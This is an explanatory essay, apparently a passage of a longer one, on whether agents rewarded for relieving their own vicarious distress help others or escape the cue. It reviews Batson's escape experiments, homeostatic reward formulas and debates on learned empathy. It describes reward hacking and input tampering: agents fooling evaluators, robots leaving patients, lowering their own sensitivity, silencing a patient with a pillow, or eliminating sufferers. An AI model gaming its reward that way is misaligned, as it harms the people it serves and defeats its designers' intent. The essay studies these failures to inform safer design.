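# Whether agents rewarded for relieving their own vicarious distress learn to help or to look away

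## Vicarious distress and the choice between helping and leaving

Seeing another person suffer usually causes an unpleasant state called vicarious distress, which can move people to help or to leave. For example, someone in a waiting room who sees a stranger doubled up in pain may feel alarmed and upset. She is likely to feel better whether she goes over to help him or walks out, but only going over does anything for the stranger.

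An engineer could put a machine in the same position. Suppose a care robot has an internal signal that turns negative whenever a nearby patient is in pain, and its training rewards it when the signal recovers. That signal is vicarious distress in an artificial agent, whether or not the robot feels anything. The robot can fetch a nurse, or it can roll into the corridor, where its sensors don't detect the patient's pain. If both restore the signal and the corridor is closer, the reward gives the robot no reason to help the patient.

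Some researchers want to build roughly this kind of agent. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) proposes extending the self that an artificial agent regulates to include the needs of others, and cites simulations in which agents helped only when a partner's deficit counted as part of their own. Such an agent might still stop helping if it found an easier way to meet its own needs. Psychologists have studied this problem in people for over forty years.

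### Personal distress and empathic concern

The social psychologist C. Daniel Batson and his colleagues divide what an observer feels into two kinds, personal distress and empathic concern. Their review of the evidence, *Distress and empathy* (Batson, Fultz and Schoenrade, 1987), lists alarmed, upset, worried and disturbed among the feelings of personal distress, which is about oneself. Empathic concern, which they simply call empathy, is about the person in need and includes feeling sympathetic, moved, compassionate and tender. An observer can feel both at once.

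Batson and Shaw (1991), in *Evidence for Altruism*, grant that empathic concern for someone who is suffering is probably unpleasant, as personal distress is, but they claim that the two feelings produce different goals. Personal distress gives the observer the goal of ending her own distress, while empathic concern gives her the goal of ending the other person's need. Batson and Shaw call a motive egoistic if its ultimate goal is one's own welfare and altruistic if its ultimate goal is someone else's.

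Here, an "ultimate" goal is an end in itself, and anything else a person pursues is a means to it. If she finds an easier means, she can drop the old one, and once she reaches the ultimate goal, the motive disappears. So a woman who helps a stranger in order to calm down will stop once she is calm, even if the stranger still needs help. Taking pleasure in having helped does not make a motive egoistic on this definition, because the pleasure can result from reaching a goal without being the goal itself.

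Knowing that someone suffers is different from either feeling, and an agent can read another's state well without doing anything about it. In *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (2026), simulated agents share the same machinery for predicting a partner's behavior but differ in how much weight they give to the partner's welfare. Pairs that gave it no weight remained in mutual defection, while pairs that gave it some weight converged on cooperation.

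### What a reward pays for

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each step the agent is in some state *s*, takes an action *a*, and receives a number *r*, the reward. Its policy, written π, is the rule that takes it from states to actions. As Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, set out the standard problem, training looks for the policy with the highest expected value of

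r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1, so that later rewards count for less. Because the sum runs into the future, an agent can learn to accept a loss now for a larger gain later. For the care robot, the state includes the patient's condition and the robot's position, and the actions include fetching a nurse and rolling away. The reward is whatever the designer decided to pay for.

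The robot has no direct access to the patient's condition, however. In the general framework of Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the environment sends the agent an observation, the agent uses it to update an internal state, and the policy chooses an action based on that state. The patient's pain, the sensor reading and the robot's distress signal are thus separate quantities, and one can change without the others changing.

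A designer can attach the reward at different points along this chain. An agent receives a self-relief reward when its own vicarious distress falls, whatever the cause. An other-state reward depends on the other's actual condition, whether or not the agent perceives it. The two rewards may train much the same behavior while the robot has to stay and watch, but they train different behavior once it can reach the corridor.

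The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) states that the reward signal defines the agent's goal. Training does optimize that signal, but the designer may have intended something else. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot whose designer wants a tidy house and rewards it for reducing visible clutter. The robot can earn that reward by hiding things under tables. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a hypothetical cleaning robot that is rewarded for not seeing any mess and closes its eyes. An observer who looks away from suffering to relieve its own distress is doing nearly the same thing.

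The robot with closed eyes was a thought experiment, but trained agents have done comparable things. Dharna and colleagues collect first-hand accounts of such behavior. In one, people watched a simulated robot hand and judged whether it had grasped an object. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to hold it. In another, an agent playing the dungeon game NetHack had to reach a character called the Oracle, several levels down. It succeeded 40 percent of the time, which no earlier method had managed, by staying on the first level and eating a yellow mold that causes hallucinations. Hallucination makes every monster's appearance keep changing at random. Sooner or later a monster next to the agent looked like the Oracle, and the reward function counted that as reaching the Oracle.

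Neither agent's training involved anyone's distress, so the accounts apply to vicarious distress only by analogy. They do show that training can produce the appearance of success instead of real success when the appearance earns as much reward and is easier to produce. In the NetHack case, earlier learning algorithms had not found the trick in the same environment, and the researchers suspected that theirs found it because it explored better. An agent that keeps helping may therefore just not have discovered that leaving would also relieve its distress.

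*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) distinguishes two faults. In the first, a reward measures exactly what its designer built it to measure, but that quantity is a poor stand-in for what the designer wanted. In the second, the agent interferes with the measurement. This interference is input tampering when the agent changes the information the reward function reads instead of the condition that information is meant to reflect. A self-relief reward can lead to either fault. When the robot rolls into the corridor, its distress signal works as designed, because there is no pain within range. When it covers its own camera, it tampers with the input. The patient is equally badly off in both cases, but the fixes differ. The corridor case needs a better choice of what to reward, while the camera case needs an architecture that prevents the agent from interfering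 with its own reward signal.

### The escape test

Helping does not by itself reveal the helper's goal. In 1714 the satirist Bernard Mandeville argued that there is no merit in saving a baby about to fall into a fire, because the rescuer acts to spare himself the pain of watching it fall. The rescue looks the same whether or not Mandeville was right about the motive. Asking the rescuer will not settle the question either. *Altruism*, an article in the psychology magazine In-Mind, points out that people often do not know their ultimate goals in such matters, or will not tell.

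Batson and Shaw use a story to show how to identify a person's motive when their behavior fits two explanations. Suzie, who loves music, is unusually attentive one morning to her well-off colleague Frank. He wonders whether she likes him or hopes that he will take her to a concert. At lunchtime she receives two tickets from her father, and she walks past Frank to invite John. Her behavior fitted both explanations while Frank was her only way to get to the concert, but inviting John once she had tickets fitted only the explanation that she wanted to go to the concert.

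The escape test applies this reasoning to distress. In experiments that began in 1981, Batson's group had people watch someone apparently suffer electric shocks and gave them a chance to take that person's place. Some learned that they would have to keep watching if they declined, and others that they could leave. Leaving ends the observer's exposure to the suffering but doesn't help the other person. An easy exit should therefore reduce helping if the observer's goal is to end her own distress, but make no difference if her goal is to end the other person's.

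Observers can be divided into four groups by how much empathic concern they feel and how easily they can leave. Two hypotheses make different predictions about which groups will help. According to the aversive-arousal reduction hypothesis, people who feel concern help for the same reason as everyone else, to get rid of an unpleasant feeling. People should then help less when leaving is easy, however much concern they feel. The empathy-altruism hypothesis predicts this drop only among people with little concern, so every group should help at a high rate except those who feel little concern and can easily leave. Batson and Shaw call this a one-versus-three pattern. Because both hypotheses predict the same drop among people with little concern, the test between them is whether people with a lot of concern also help less when leaving is easy.

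Batson and Shaw expect altruists, like anyone else, to weigh the burden of helping and to decline when it is too great. But the ease of leaving should not change how often they help.

The test also works only if leaving relieves the observer's distress. Physical escape means leaving the scene, so that she no longer perceives the suffering. Psychological escape means that she also stops thinking about it or being troubled by it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* calls the assumption that physical escape brings psychological escape "out of sight, out of mind". If people with strong concern expect the memory to keep troubling them after they leave, an egoist among them has good reason to stay and help, so the two hypotheses make the same prediction.

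Someone who keeps helping even when leaving is easy may do so for reasons other than altruism. She may fear guilt, or want to uphold a principle of justice, a motive the Stanford Encyclopedia counts as neither egoistic nor altruistic. She may also be acting from habit, repeating what was rewarded in the past regardless of what it achieves now. For artificial agents, habit looks like the most serious of these alternatives. An agent that learned its policy where there was no exit may keep helping after one opens, because it has never tried leaving. A fair version of the test for a learning agent would let it try the exit and then keep learning.

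Words like "egoistic" also may not fully apply to such an agent. Batson and Shaw reserve them for goal-directed behavior, which they think few species are capable of, and a small neural network may have nothing that deserves to be called an ultimate goal. Even then, the test can show whether behavior follows the agent's own signal or the other's condition when the two diverge. A selfish-looking reward also does not settle what an agent ends up wanting. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a proposal by Piccinini and Schulz that a creature can acquire an ultimate desire for another's well-being through reward. They count this as "non-classical" altruism, which is altruistic in content but self-serving in origin.

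### Ways of looking away

Batson and Shaw list three things that relieve vicarious distress: helping, having someone else help, and escaping exposure. When someone else helps, the sufferer still gets what he needs, so this isn't a way of looking away, and an altruist should be just as content with it. Walking out is the simplest way to relieve the distress without helping, but escape also includes other ways of avoiding exposure.

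Avoiding means not sensing the cue. A pedestrian who spots a homeless man ahead and crosses the street has avoided the cue, and so has the robot in the corridor. Muting means sensing the cue but responding weakly to it, like a nurse on a ward for the dying who sees each patient clearly but has trained herself to feel less. A robot could do this by turning down the gain on its distress signal, if it had access to its own settings. Reinterpreting means judging that the other is not suffering or does not matter, as when a passer-by decides that the man on the pavement is drunk rather than ill, or that he is to blame for his condition.

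People may turn away from suffering to escape empathic concern as well as distress. In-Mind suggests that nurses and pedestrians may try not to feel concern because they foresee that it would make them want to help. Batson and Shaw describe how altruistically motivated people may deny the need or think less of the sufferer when helping would demand too much. These responses don't relieve the sufferer's need, but they remove the concern that made the person want to relieve it. Altruistic motivation can therefore also end without helping, and the escape test rules out only some of the ways this can happen.

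An observer can also silence the source of its distress by acting on the sufferer rather than on itself. A parent who gives a hungry baby a pacifier stops the crying but not the hunger. This response is the hardest of these to tell from help because the observer stays, pays attention and produces a visible improvement. A robot whose distress signal depended on the sound of crying could stay in the room and earn its reward the same way.

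### What each kind of evidence can show

No experiment seems to have trained an artificial agent on vicarious distress while also giving it an easy way to switch the distress off. The evidence about such an agent is therefore indirect, and each source has different limitations.

Calculating the burden of each action can show which one maximizes a reward for self-relief, though a real learner may never find that action. Experiments on people directly vary the option to leave, so they match the question most closely, but people have memories, an upbringing and a capacity for guilt that a reward function need not include. Rats can learn over many trials what freeing a companion or running away does for them. In that respect they resemble a reinforcement learner more than student volunteers do, but researchers have to guess more about what they feel.

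Researchers know what a simulated agent is rewarded for because they specify the reward. Yoshida and Man gave one agent access to food and made its partner dependent on it. The agent learned to share only when the partner's deficit counted toward its own drive, the quantity it was rewarded for reducing. In the simplest version, it could eat the food or pass it to its partner, but it couldn't leave, turn away or weaken the link between the partner's deficit and its own drive. The result is good evidence that such a link can produce helping, but little evidence about whether the agent would still help if it had a way out. Simulated agents that can reset their needs do have a shortcut, but those needs are their own rather than a partner's. Language models can encounter descriptions of suffering and a way out in the same conversation, but their training was not built around a distress signal,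 so their choices cannot show what a reward for relieving their own distress would have taught them.

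## What a self-relief reward asks an agent to do

The best way for an agent to earn a self-relief reward depends on which ways of lowering its distress are available and how much it must give up to use each one. The usual formula for such a reward comes from research on hunger and thirst.

### The homeostatic reward

An animal has to keep its blood sugar, its temperature and much else close to certain values, its set points. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, define an animal's drive, D, as the distance between its internal state and its set points. An outcome is rewarding to the extent that it reduces the drive. The psychologist Clark Hull had proposed something similar in the 1940s, and Keramati and Gutkin turned the idea into a reward that a learning algorithm can use. In Yoshida and Man's notation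 it is

r = β(Dₜ − Dₜ₊₁)

where Dₜ is the drive at one time step, Dₜ₊₁ is the drive at the next, and β is a positive constant that sets the size of the reward. The reward is positive when the drive falls and negative when it rises.

Keramati and Gutkin wrote about bodily needs and left social rewards as an open problem. Yoshida and Man include another's needs by adding the partner's drive to the agent's own:

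D = D(self) + w × D(other)

They set the weight w to 0.5. The second term is the agent's vicarious distress.

The reward depends only on the drive before and after, so it is the same whatever made the drive fall. Suppose a patient's distress is 1 and the care robot currently has no needs of its own, so its drive is 0.5. If the robot fetches a nurse and the patient recovers, its drive falls to 0 and it earns 0.5β. It would earn the same by rolling into the corridor, unplugging its microphone, or waiting until the pain passed.

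This assumes that the robot gets D(other) from its sensors. In Yoshida and Man's first simulations, the program supplied the partner's true energy level at every step, so the partner's hunger would have affected the agent's reward wherever the agent was. Their reward was therefore an other-state reward. The same formula becomes a self-relief reward when the agent has to perceive the other's condition itself.

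The formula also penalizes the agent for becoming distressed. When the robot enters the patient's room, its drive rises from 0 to 0.5 and it loses 0.5β, so it would do better to stay out. An agent can learn to act before such a loss occurs. Keramati and Gutkin simulated an experiment in which animals received a daily injection of alcohol after a warning cue. Alcohol lowers body temperature, but over eight days the drop gradually disappeared as the animals learned to counteract it when the cue came. The simulated agent learned the same response from the homeostatic reward, and it too acted before its temperature changed. A robot could likewise learn which corridor leads to moaning and take another route. It would then show no distress or relief, and observers would not see it abandon anyone.

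An agent that maximizes this reward over time does more than chase moments of relief. Keramati and Gutkin proved that when the discount factor γ is below 1, the policy that earns the most discounted reward is also the one that keeps the discounted sum of the drive lowest. Every value of D after the first enters the total twice, once with a minus sign at the end of a step and once with a plus sign, and an extra factor of γ, at the start of the next step. If the agent ends at its set point, what remains is

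total reward = β[D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)]

The agent cannot change D₀, the drive it starts with, so it earns the most reward by keeping later values of the drive small. In effect, every step at which it feels distress reduces its total reward.

If γ equals 1, the total reward depends only on the first and last values of the drive, which limits how much the agent can earn. A robot that watched the patient suffer until the pain passed would earn as much as one that helped at once.

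### A worked example

Take an invented example in which the patient's distress is 1 per step and will last 10 steps unless someone helps. The robot's own distress is half the patient's, so it totals 5 if the robot stays and does nothing. Fetching a nurse takes 3 units of effort and ends the patient's distress at once. Leaving takes 0.5 units if the door is open and 4 if the robot has to force it. Effort is measured in units of distress, as though it raised the robot's drive for a while. Discounting makes little difference when γ is close to 1. At γ = 0.99, for example, the total for staying and doing nothing is about 4.8 instead of 5.

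A self-relief agent picks the action with the smallest penalty. Helping has a penalty of 3, while leaving has a penalty of 0.5 if the door is open and 4 if it is stuck, so the agent leaves when the door is open and helps when it is stuck. An agent with an other-state reward and the same weight is still penalized for the patient's distress after it leaves. This raises its penalty for leaving to 5.5 through the open door and 9 through the stuck one, so it helps in both cases.

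| Agent | Stay and do nothing | Help | Leave, easy | Leave, difficult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-relief, no distress after leaving | 5 | 3 | 0.5 | 4 |
| Self-relief, 60% of distress persists | 5 | 3 | 3.5 | 7 |
| Other-state | 5 | 3 | 5.5 | 9 |

The first and last rows match the behavior that Batson and Shaw expect from egoistic and altruistic helpers. The middle row shows why their test works only if leaving brings relief. If 60 percent of the distress persists once the robot is in the corridor, the total penalty for leaving by the open door is 0.5 + 3 = 3.5, and a purely self-relieving robot stays to help. With these numbers, it helps whenever more than half of the distress persists. If all of it persists, the penalties are the same as for the other-state agent, and no experiment that varies only the door could distinguish the two.

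A learning agent can find out how much distress persists only by leaving, perhaps many times, while the patient goes without help.

An other-state reward doesn't guarantee help either. If fetching the nurse carries a penalty of 6, the other-state agent stays and does nothing, since the penalty for that is only 5. The self-relief agent leaves, even if it has to force the door. Neither agent helps a patient who has only five steps of distress left, because the penalty is 2.5 for enduring them and 3 for helping. Impatience has a similar effect. At γ = 0.5, the agent discounts later steps so heavily that ten steps of felt distress carry a total penalty of only about 1, so it won't accept a penalty of 3 now to avoid them.

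Making the robot more sensitive to distress can change the self-relief agent's choice only if some of the distress persists after it leaves. Doubling the weight to 1 raises the penalty for doing nothing to 10, and the other-state agent will then accept a penalty of 6 to help. The self-relief agent now has a stronger reason to end its distress, but it can still do so by leaving through the open door for a penalty of 0.5. If 60 percent of the distress persists, leaving carries a penalty of 6.5, so the self-relief agent helps instead.

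Blocking the door doesn't ensure that the robot will help if it can change its own settings. Suppose it can lower the weight from 0.5 to 0.1 for a penalty of 1. Enduring all ten steps then adds a penalty of 1, for a total of 2, which is less than the penalty for either helping or forcing the door. The robot therefore stays in the room without helping the patient.

The size of β doesn't affect any of these choices as long as effort is part of the drive, but it does matter if the designer subtracts effort from the reward separately. With γ = 0.99 and β = 1, avoiding all ten steps of distress adds only about 0.05 to the total reward, so no agent would accept a deduction of 3 to avoid them. A designer who saw such a robot ignore the patient might wrongly conclude that it had no vicarious distress.

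### Sympathy Reward

The robot's exits are a door and a dial. People have more of them, according to the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes. Byrnes (2025), in *Social drives 1*, treats the brain as a reinforcement learner with dozens of inborn rewards. Sympathy Reward, as he calls one group of them, makes it pleasant when a friend or someone admired seems happy and unpleasant when that person seems to suffer. It depends on how the other person seems to be doing, which can differ from how they are doing. He lists five ways in which it can fail to respond to someone's suffering:

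- The observer isn't thinking about the other person at all.
- She is thinking about him but doesn't feel, at a gut level, that he is a person. She may be looking at his deformities instead of his face, or see him as a kind of machine.
- She sees him as an enemy, so that his suffering feels good.
- She sees him as unimportant, which weakens her sympathy without removing it.
- She has the impression that he is doing well when he isn't.

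Each of these changes a term in the robot's drive. Not thinking of someone, or believing that he is fine, removes D(other) from the sum. Thinking him unimportant lowers w, and failing to see him as a person brings it close to zero. Seeing him as an enemy makes w negative, so helping him would increase the observer's drive.

Any of them can happen by accident, but Byrnes argues that Sympathy Reward also gives people a motive to bring them about. Because thinking about someone's suffering is unpleasant, people drift toward thoughts that make it less so. The simplest way to do this is to look away and think about something else. They can also persuade themselves that the sufferer deserved it or doesn't really mind.

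Byrnes therefore wonders why people ever pay attention to a suffering friend, when thinking about something else is so easy. Part of his answer is a second reward, for being someone others would admire, and part is anxiety, which brings attention back to a worry whether or not the person wants to think about it. He also mentions love and a general drive to think about other people and spend time with them.

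Anxiety of this kind works like the robot's persistence term. It keeps some of the distress in the observer's mind after she has left, which makes leaving less worthwhile. The drive for company gives her a reason to stay that is unrelated to relief. If Byrnes is right, a designer who copied only Sympathy Reward into a machine would leave out much of what keeps people from looking away.

Looking away is also easier when the other person has little power. A commenter on an earlier essay by Byrnes pointed out that people who find it unpleasant to imagine such a person's feelings can stop imagining them with almost no consequences. A manager can ignore the cleaner's mood for years, while an employee who ignored her manager's mood would soon get into trouble. By this reasoning, vicarious distress is least reliable as a motive to help the people who most depend on others' help.

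Byrnes supports his account with everyday examples and a theory of how the brain might work. He doubts that psychological experiments could settle it, because he thinks almost any result would be easy to explain afterward. The account is best read as a list of ways an engineer should expect agents to escape their distress, since it doesn't measure how often people use them.

### Closing one's eyes to the spider

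Byrnes uses the example that closing your eyes doesn't make you feel better about a large spider on the wall to explain how a reward can persist after its cue is gone. Evolution could produce a detector that responds to the sight of a spider with a negative reward, but not one that detects a spider nearby but out of sight, because no particular sensation goes with that situation.

Suppose the brain computed its reward only from visual input. A person who had learned to fear visible spiders might at first fear hidden ones too, because the two situations are similar. But the negative reward would stop when she closed her eyes, so she would learn to distinguish the two situations. She would come to treat hidden spiders as harmless and closing her eyes as a good way to deal with spiders.

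Byrnes proposes that the brain avoids this by generalizing before it computes the reward. A predictor learns which thoughts and situations tend to go with the sight of a spider, and its output feeds into the reward. Believing that a spider is nearby then produces a negative reward even if the person closes her eyes. He suggests that a similar predictor makes it painful to think about an absent friend's suffering.

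A robot with such a predictor would stay distressed in the corridor for as long as it believed the patient was in pain. With enough of this persistence, the robot in the example would help. But it could still relieve its distress without helping, either by turning its attention to another task or by coming to believe that the nurse had already visited.

Another danger of a reward that depends on an agent's beliefs is that training could change those beliefs to get more reward, which would teach the agent to believe whatever feels best. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026), also by Byrnes, argues that the brain is partly protected because it stores beliefs and desires separately. It updates beliefs when predictions fail, and reward changes only desires. So finding a friend's pain unpleasant to think about doesn't directly erase the belief that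 she is in pain.

Byrnes concedes that this protection is incomplete. If an agent stumbles on a way of thinking that avoids the unpleasant reward, the reward will strengthen it, and can also strengthen small steps toward it. A nurse who happens to study the chart instead of the patient's face feels a little better, so she does it more often. She still knows the patient is in pain and could say so, but that knowledge has less effect on what she wants to do.

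### Whether a learned signal survives training

Yoshida and Man built the partner's drive into the reward by hand. Some researchers think an agent could acquire vicarious distress without this. *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* (Millidge, 2023) starts from the fact that no animal can experience the reward of every possible situation. The brain therefore has to learn a reward model, which predicts how good or bad a situation will be from the brain's internal representation of it. Millidge argues that "I am in pain" and "she is in pain" have similar representations, because separate concepts for oneself and others would take about twice the storage and twice the data. The reward model has learned that one's own pain is bad, so it also gives her pain a bad score. Millidge calls this a misgeneralization and thinks empathy begins with it.

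On this view, empathy should be stronger toward those who are more like oneself. Millidge points out that people empathize more with their own group and with more closely related species. He hopes that an AI system with a learned reward model might come to care about people in the same way, if it represented their experiences much as it represented its own.

Byrnes objected in the comments with an example about chocolate. Someone who likes chocolate might at first expect a reward when she sees another person eat some. But she gets no chocolate herself, so the prediction is wrong and her reward model updates. After enough such errors, seeing other people eat chocolate should no longer make her expect a reward.

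*Against empathy-by-default* (Byrnes, 2024) argues that a reward model will learn to score one's own experiences and other people's separately if it can represent the difference. Tofu and feta look alike, so a child who loves tofu may be pleased to see feta for the first time, but the pleasure lasts only until the first bite. Adults have no trouble liking one and disliking the other. The difference between eating tofu and watching a friend eat it is at least as obvious, and anyone who couldn't represent it would make terrible predictions about the world. Byrnes grants that a baby who likes hugs may briefly enjoy seeing someone else get one, that thoughts about oneself and about others continue to share some neurons, and that evolution may have used this overlap. But since adults do feel for other people, he concludes that the brain must have some specific mechanism that keeps the feeling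 from being trained away.

Millidge accepted much of this. He agreed that strong optimization would probably eliminate the effect, which he described as a hook that further training could strengthen. He also suggested that the brain may respond to these mistaken predictions with real rewards, which would prevent learning from correcting them. This is close to the kind of mechanism Byrnes asked for.

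Millidge and Byrnes still disagree about why people who see a lot of suffering become less sensitive to it. Millidge thinks this often happens because the observer keeps predicting pain for herself, and the prediction fades when the pain doesn't come. Byrnes suspects it is mostly avoidance, with people learning to direct their attention away from whatever sets off an unpleasant reaction. Millidge replied that if reward shaped attention in this way, people would also seek out other people's pleasures to share in them, and he doesn't think they do this as much as Byrnes's explanation implies.

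The two explanations call for different remedies, though the agent's indifference would look much the same in either case. If the signal has faded, the agent no longer has any distress to relieve, and it may neither help nor leave. If the agent has learned to avoid the signal, the distress would return if something made it pay attention.

Another commenter suggested that the feeling could survive without any special mechanism when other people's welfare predicts one's own, as it does for a small child who depends on her parents. The reward model's bad score for a parent's distress would then be accurate. Byrnes replied that the child should unlearn this once she no longer depends on them. Driving a car was illegal and dangerous for him throughout his childhood, yet he started driving without hesitation when he was old enough.

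Byrnes's argument is stronger for an agent that keeps learning, and after Millidge's concession the two mostly agree on that point. But Byrnes's objection applies only to spillover, where the agent's reward doesn't depend on its partner. When a designer adds the partner's drive to the agent's, the predicted distress does occur, so there is no error to correct. Unlike people, an artificial agent may also stop learning when its training ends. If that happens before the correction is complete, some of the spillover could remain for as long as the agent is in use.

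### Silencing the source

An agent that can neither leave nor adjust its own distress signal may still be able to change the cue that triggers it. Suppose the robot's distress depends on the sound of the patient's moaning, and that it can put a pillow over his face at a penalty of 1. The moaning stops and so does the robot's distress. Even with the door locked, the robot gets more reward from silencing the patient than from fetching a nurse. For the other-state agent, using the pillow carries a total penalty of at least 6, because the patient suffers as much as before and probably more.

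Any reward that relies on signs of relief has this weakness, even in animals that are only looking after themselves. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that the brain estimates how much a food will reduce hunger from its taste and smell, which would explain why animals work for saccharin, a sweetener with no calories. They also discuss an experiment in which thirsty animals could peck a key for water. Animals that got the water by mouth learned to peck, but those that got the same amount through a tube into the stomach did not, although it relieved their thirst just as well. Similarly, an agent that treats silence as a sign of comfort can be rewarded when someone in distress goes quiet without being comforted.

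Parents sometimes try to silence a crying baby instead of helping it. Reijneveld, van der Wal and colleagues (2004) surveyed the parents of 3,259 Dutch infants for *Infant crying and abuse*. The parents reported what they had done to stop the crying on an anonymous questionnaire that listed smothering, slapping and shaking among some twenty other actions, such as carrying the baby or offering a pacifier. Among parents of six-month-olds, 5.6 percent had smothered, slapped or shaken the baby at least once because of its crying. The true figure could be higher, since parents were reporting their own behavior.

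Parents' opinion of the crying predicted these actions better than its duration did. Of the parents who had ever judged the crying excessive, 6.1 percent had done at least one of the three, compared with 2.2 percent of other parents. The rate was about the same whether or not the baby had cried for more than three hours a day on more than three days of the past week. This fits the idea that parents who did these things were responding more to their own state than to the baby's. But the evidence is weak, because the data on duration covered only one week, while the harmful act could have happened at any time since birth. A parent who had once shaken the baby might also be more likely to remember the crying as excessive.

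These parents may not have been feeling vicarious distress either. The CDC's public information page *About Abusive Head Trauma* links such injuries to a caregiver's anger or frustration at the crying. A loud noise is unpleasant whatever it means, and a parent can want it to stop without sharing the baby's misery. If an artificial agent's distress signal responded to the sound of crying, its reward would be the same whether the signal represented sympathy or annoyance.

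An agent can silence the distress itself as well as its display. Byrnes observes that sympathy gives people some motive to slip an antidepressant into an unhappy person's drink, and that the same motive once contributed to lobotomies. He thinks the wish for approval usually prevents this. A drug that worked would end the patient's distress, so even an agent with an other-state reward might choose it if the reward measured only how the patient felt. The man with the broken leg would then be cheerful while his leg went untreated. To rule this out, the reward has to depend on the need behind the distress as well as the distress itself.

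People can also exploit an agent that responds to displays of distress. Byrnes notes that anyone who cares about how others feel can be manipulated by someone good at faking feelings. A care robot that went to whoever moaned the loudest would teach its patients to moan and neglect those who suffered quietly.

The most complete way to end distress is to remove its source. In *Your Robot Will Feel You Now*, a chapter on empathy in robots, Lim and Yalçin (2026) ask whether anyone should build machines that really feel sorry for people. They suggest that such a machine might need something like pain, which could start from signals such as a low battery or an overheating motor. A machine that felt pain would have a motive to reduce it, and they warn that it might try to eliminate the causes, which could include the people who came to it for empathy.

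Lim and Yalçin offer this as a possibility and describe no robot that has done it. Under the homeostatic formula, it would depend on how the designer sets D(other) when the other person is gone. If the term drops to zero, as it would for a robot whose sensors no longer detect anyone, the patient's death produces the same reward as his recovery. In Yoshida and Man's food-sharing simulation, the episode ended if either agent's energy stayed low for ten steps in a row, so the agent never reached a state in which its partner was gone and its own drive was lower as a result.

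## Experiments that gave people an easy way to leave

The robot in the worked example left when the door was open and helped when it was stuck. Batson's group gave university students much the same choice in two experiments, which Batson, Duncan and colleagues (1981) reported in *Is Empathic Emotion a Source of Altruistic Motivation?*

### Trading places with Elaine

Forty-four women at the University of Kansas took part in the first experiment, one at a time. According to Dixon's *Key Theory & Studies*, a guide for psychology students, each met a second student, Elaine, who arrived late and was secretly working with the researchers. The two drew cards for their roles, but the researchers had rigged the draw so that Elaine was always the worker and the participant was always the observer.

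The observer was supposedly there to form an impression of how Elaine performed under unpleasant conditions. She watched a scripted recording that she believed was live closed-circuit television. In it, Elaine attempted a task while receiving electric shocks at random intervals, which she clearly found very uncomfortable. After her second trial, Elaine told the assistant, Martha, that a childhood trauma had left her unusually sensitive to mild shocks. In Dixon's account, a horse had thrown her onto an electric fence. Martha suggested that the observer might be willing to take Elaine's place, and the experimenter then asked the observer whether she would.

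Some observers who refused would have to watch eight more trials, while the others were free to go. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the researchers also varied empathic concern by changing how similar Elaine seemed to each observer. Several weeks earlier, each woman had answered questions about her values and interests. Before watching, she read a questionnaire that Elaine had supposedly filled out, with answers either very similar to her own or very different. Earlier research by Dennis Krebs had found that people react more strongly to the pain of someone like themselves and will sacrifice more to help.

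Each combination of similarity and escape had 11 women. When Elaine seemed different, 64 percent of the observers who would have to keep watching agreed to trade places, but only 18 percent of those who could leave did. When she seemed similar, 82 percent of those who would have to keep watching agreed, as did 91 percent of those who could leave.

The argument for altruism needs all four of these numbers. Mild shocks alone don't seem to explain the 91 percent, because the women who saw a dissimilar Elaine faced the same shocks and the same exit, and only 18 percent of them helped. Women who saw a dissimilar Elaine apparently weren't indifferent to her pain, since most of those who had to keep watching took her place. They seem to have helped mainly when they couldn't get away from it, whereas most of the women who saw a similar Elaine helped even when they could easily leave.

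However, a student who reads in the questionnaire that Elaine shares her values may like Elaine more, or feel a stronger duty toward her, without feeling more compassion. The other 1981 experiment varied compassion in a different way.

### The placebo experiment

This time 48 women, 12 in each group, took an inactive pill before watching Elaine. The researchers told some that the pill caused feelings like empathic concern and the rest that it caused feelings like personal distress.

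Watching someone receive shocks tends to make people feel both concern for her and distress. If a woman had heard that the pill caused concern and attributed hers to it, she would take her distress as her real reaction to Elaine. She therefore belonged to the personal distress group. A woman who attributed her distress to the pill would instead see concern as her real reaction.

The results resembled those of the similarity experiment, as the number of women who agreed to trade places shows:

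| Main feeling | Escape | Similarity experiment | Placebo experiment | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal distress | Easy | 2 of 11 (18%) | 4 of 12 (33%) | 6 of 23 (26%) |
| Personal distress | Difficult | 7 of 11 (64%) | 9 of 12 (75%) | 16 of 23 (70%) |
| Empathic concern | Easy | 10 of 11 (91%) | 10 of 12 (83%) | 20 of 23 (87%) |
| Empathic concern | Difficult | 9 of 11 (82%) | 7 of 12 (58%) | 16 of 23 (70%) |

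The researchers interpreted the similarity experiment to mean that observers felt mainly distress when Elaine was unlike them and mainly concern when she was like them. The table uses this interpretation.

The groups were so small that one woman's decision moves a percentage by 8 or 9 points. The odd-looking fall from 83 to 58 percent in the placebo experiment is a difference of three people and may well be chance. The crucial claim is that an easy exit made no difference to whether concerned women helped, and small experiments are bad at establishing that something has no effect. In the similarity experiment, a 95 percent confidence interval for this effect runs from a drop in helping of about 22 points to a rise of about 40, so the experiment could have missed a fairly large egoistic effect.

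The two experiments are more convincing together than separately. Pooling them ignores their differences, but in the combined data the interval for the effect of an easy exit on helping runs from a drop of 64 points to a drop of 15 among distressed women, and from a drop of 7 points to a rise of 40 among concerned women. The exit probably affected the two groups differently.

The researchers excluded participants who suspected that the shocks weren't real, which is reasonable because someone who sees through the act has no suffering to respond to. But they did this after the women had joined their groups. If suspicion was more common among those inclined to refuse, removing even two such women from a group of 11 would noticeably raise its rate of helping. All the participants were women watching a woman, so the 1981 results provide little evidence about men.

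### Two other explanations

The similarity experiment may have had a ceiling effect. If nearly all the concerned women helped when they could leave, the share who helped could hardly have been higher when they couldn't. This could have hidden the difference that egoism predicts.

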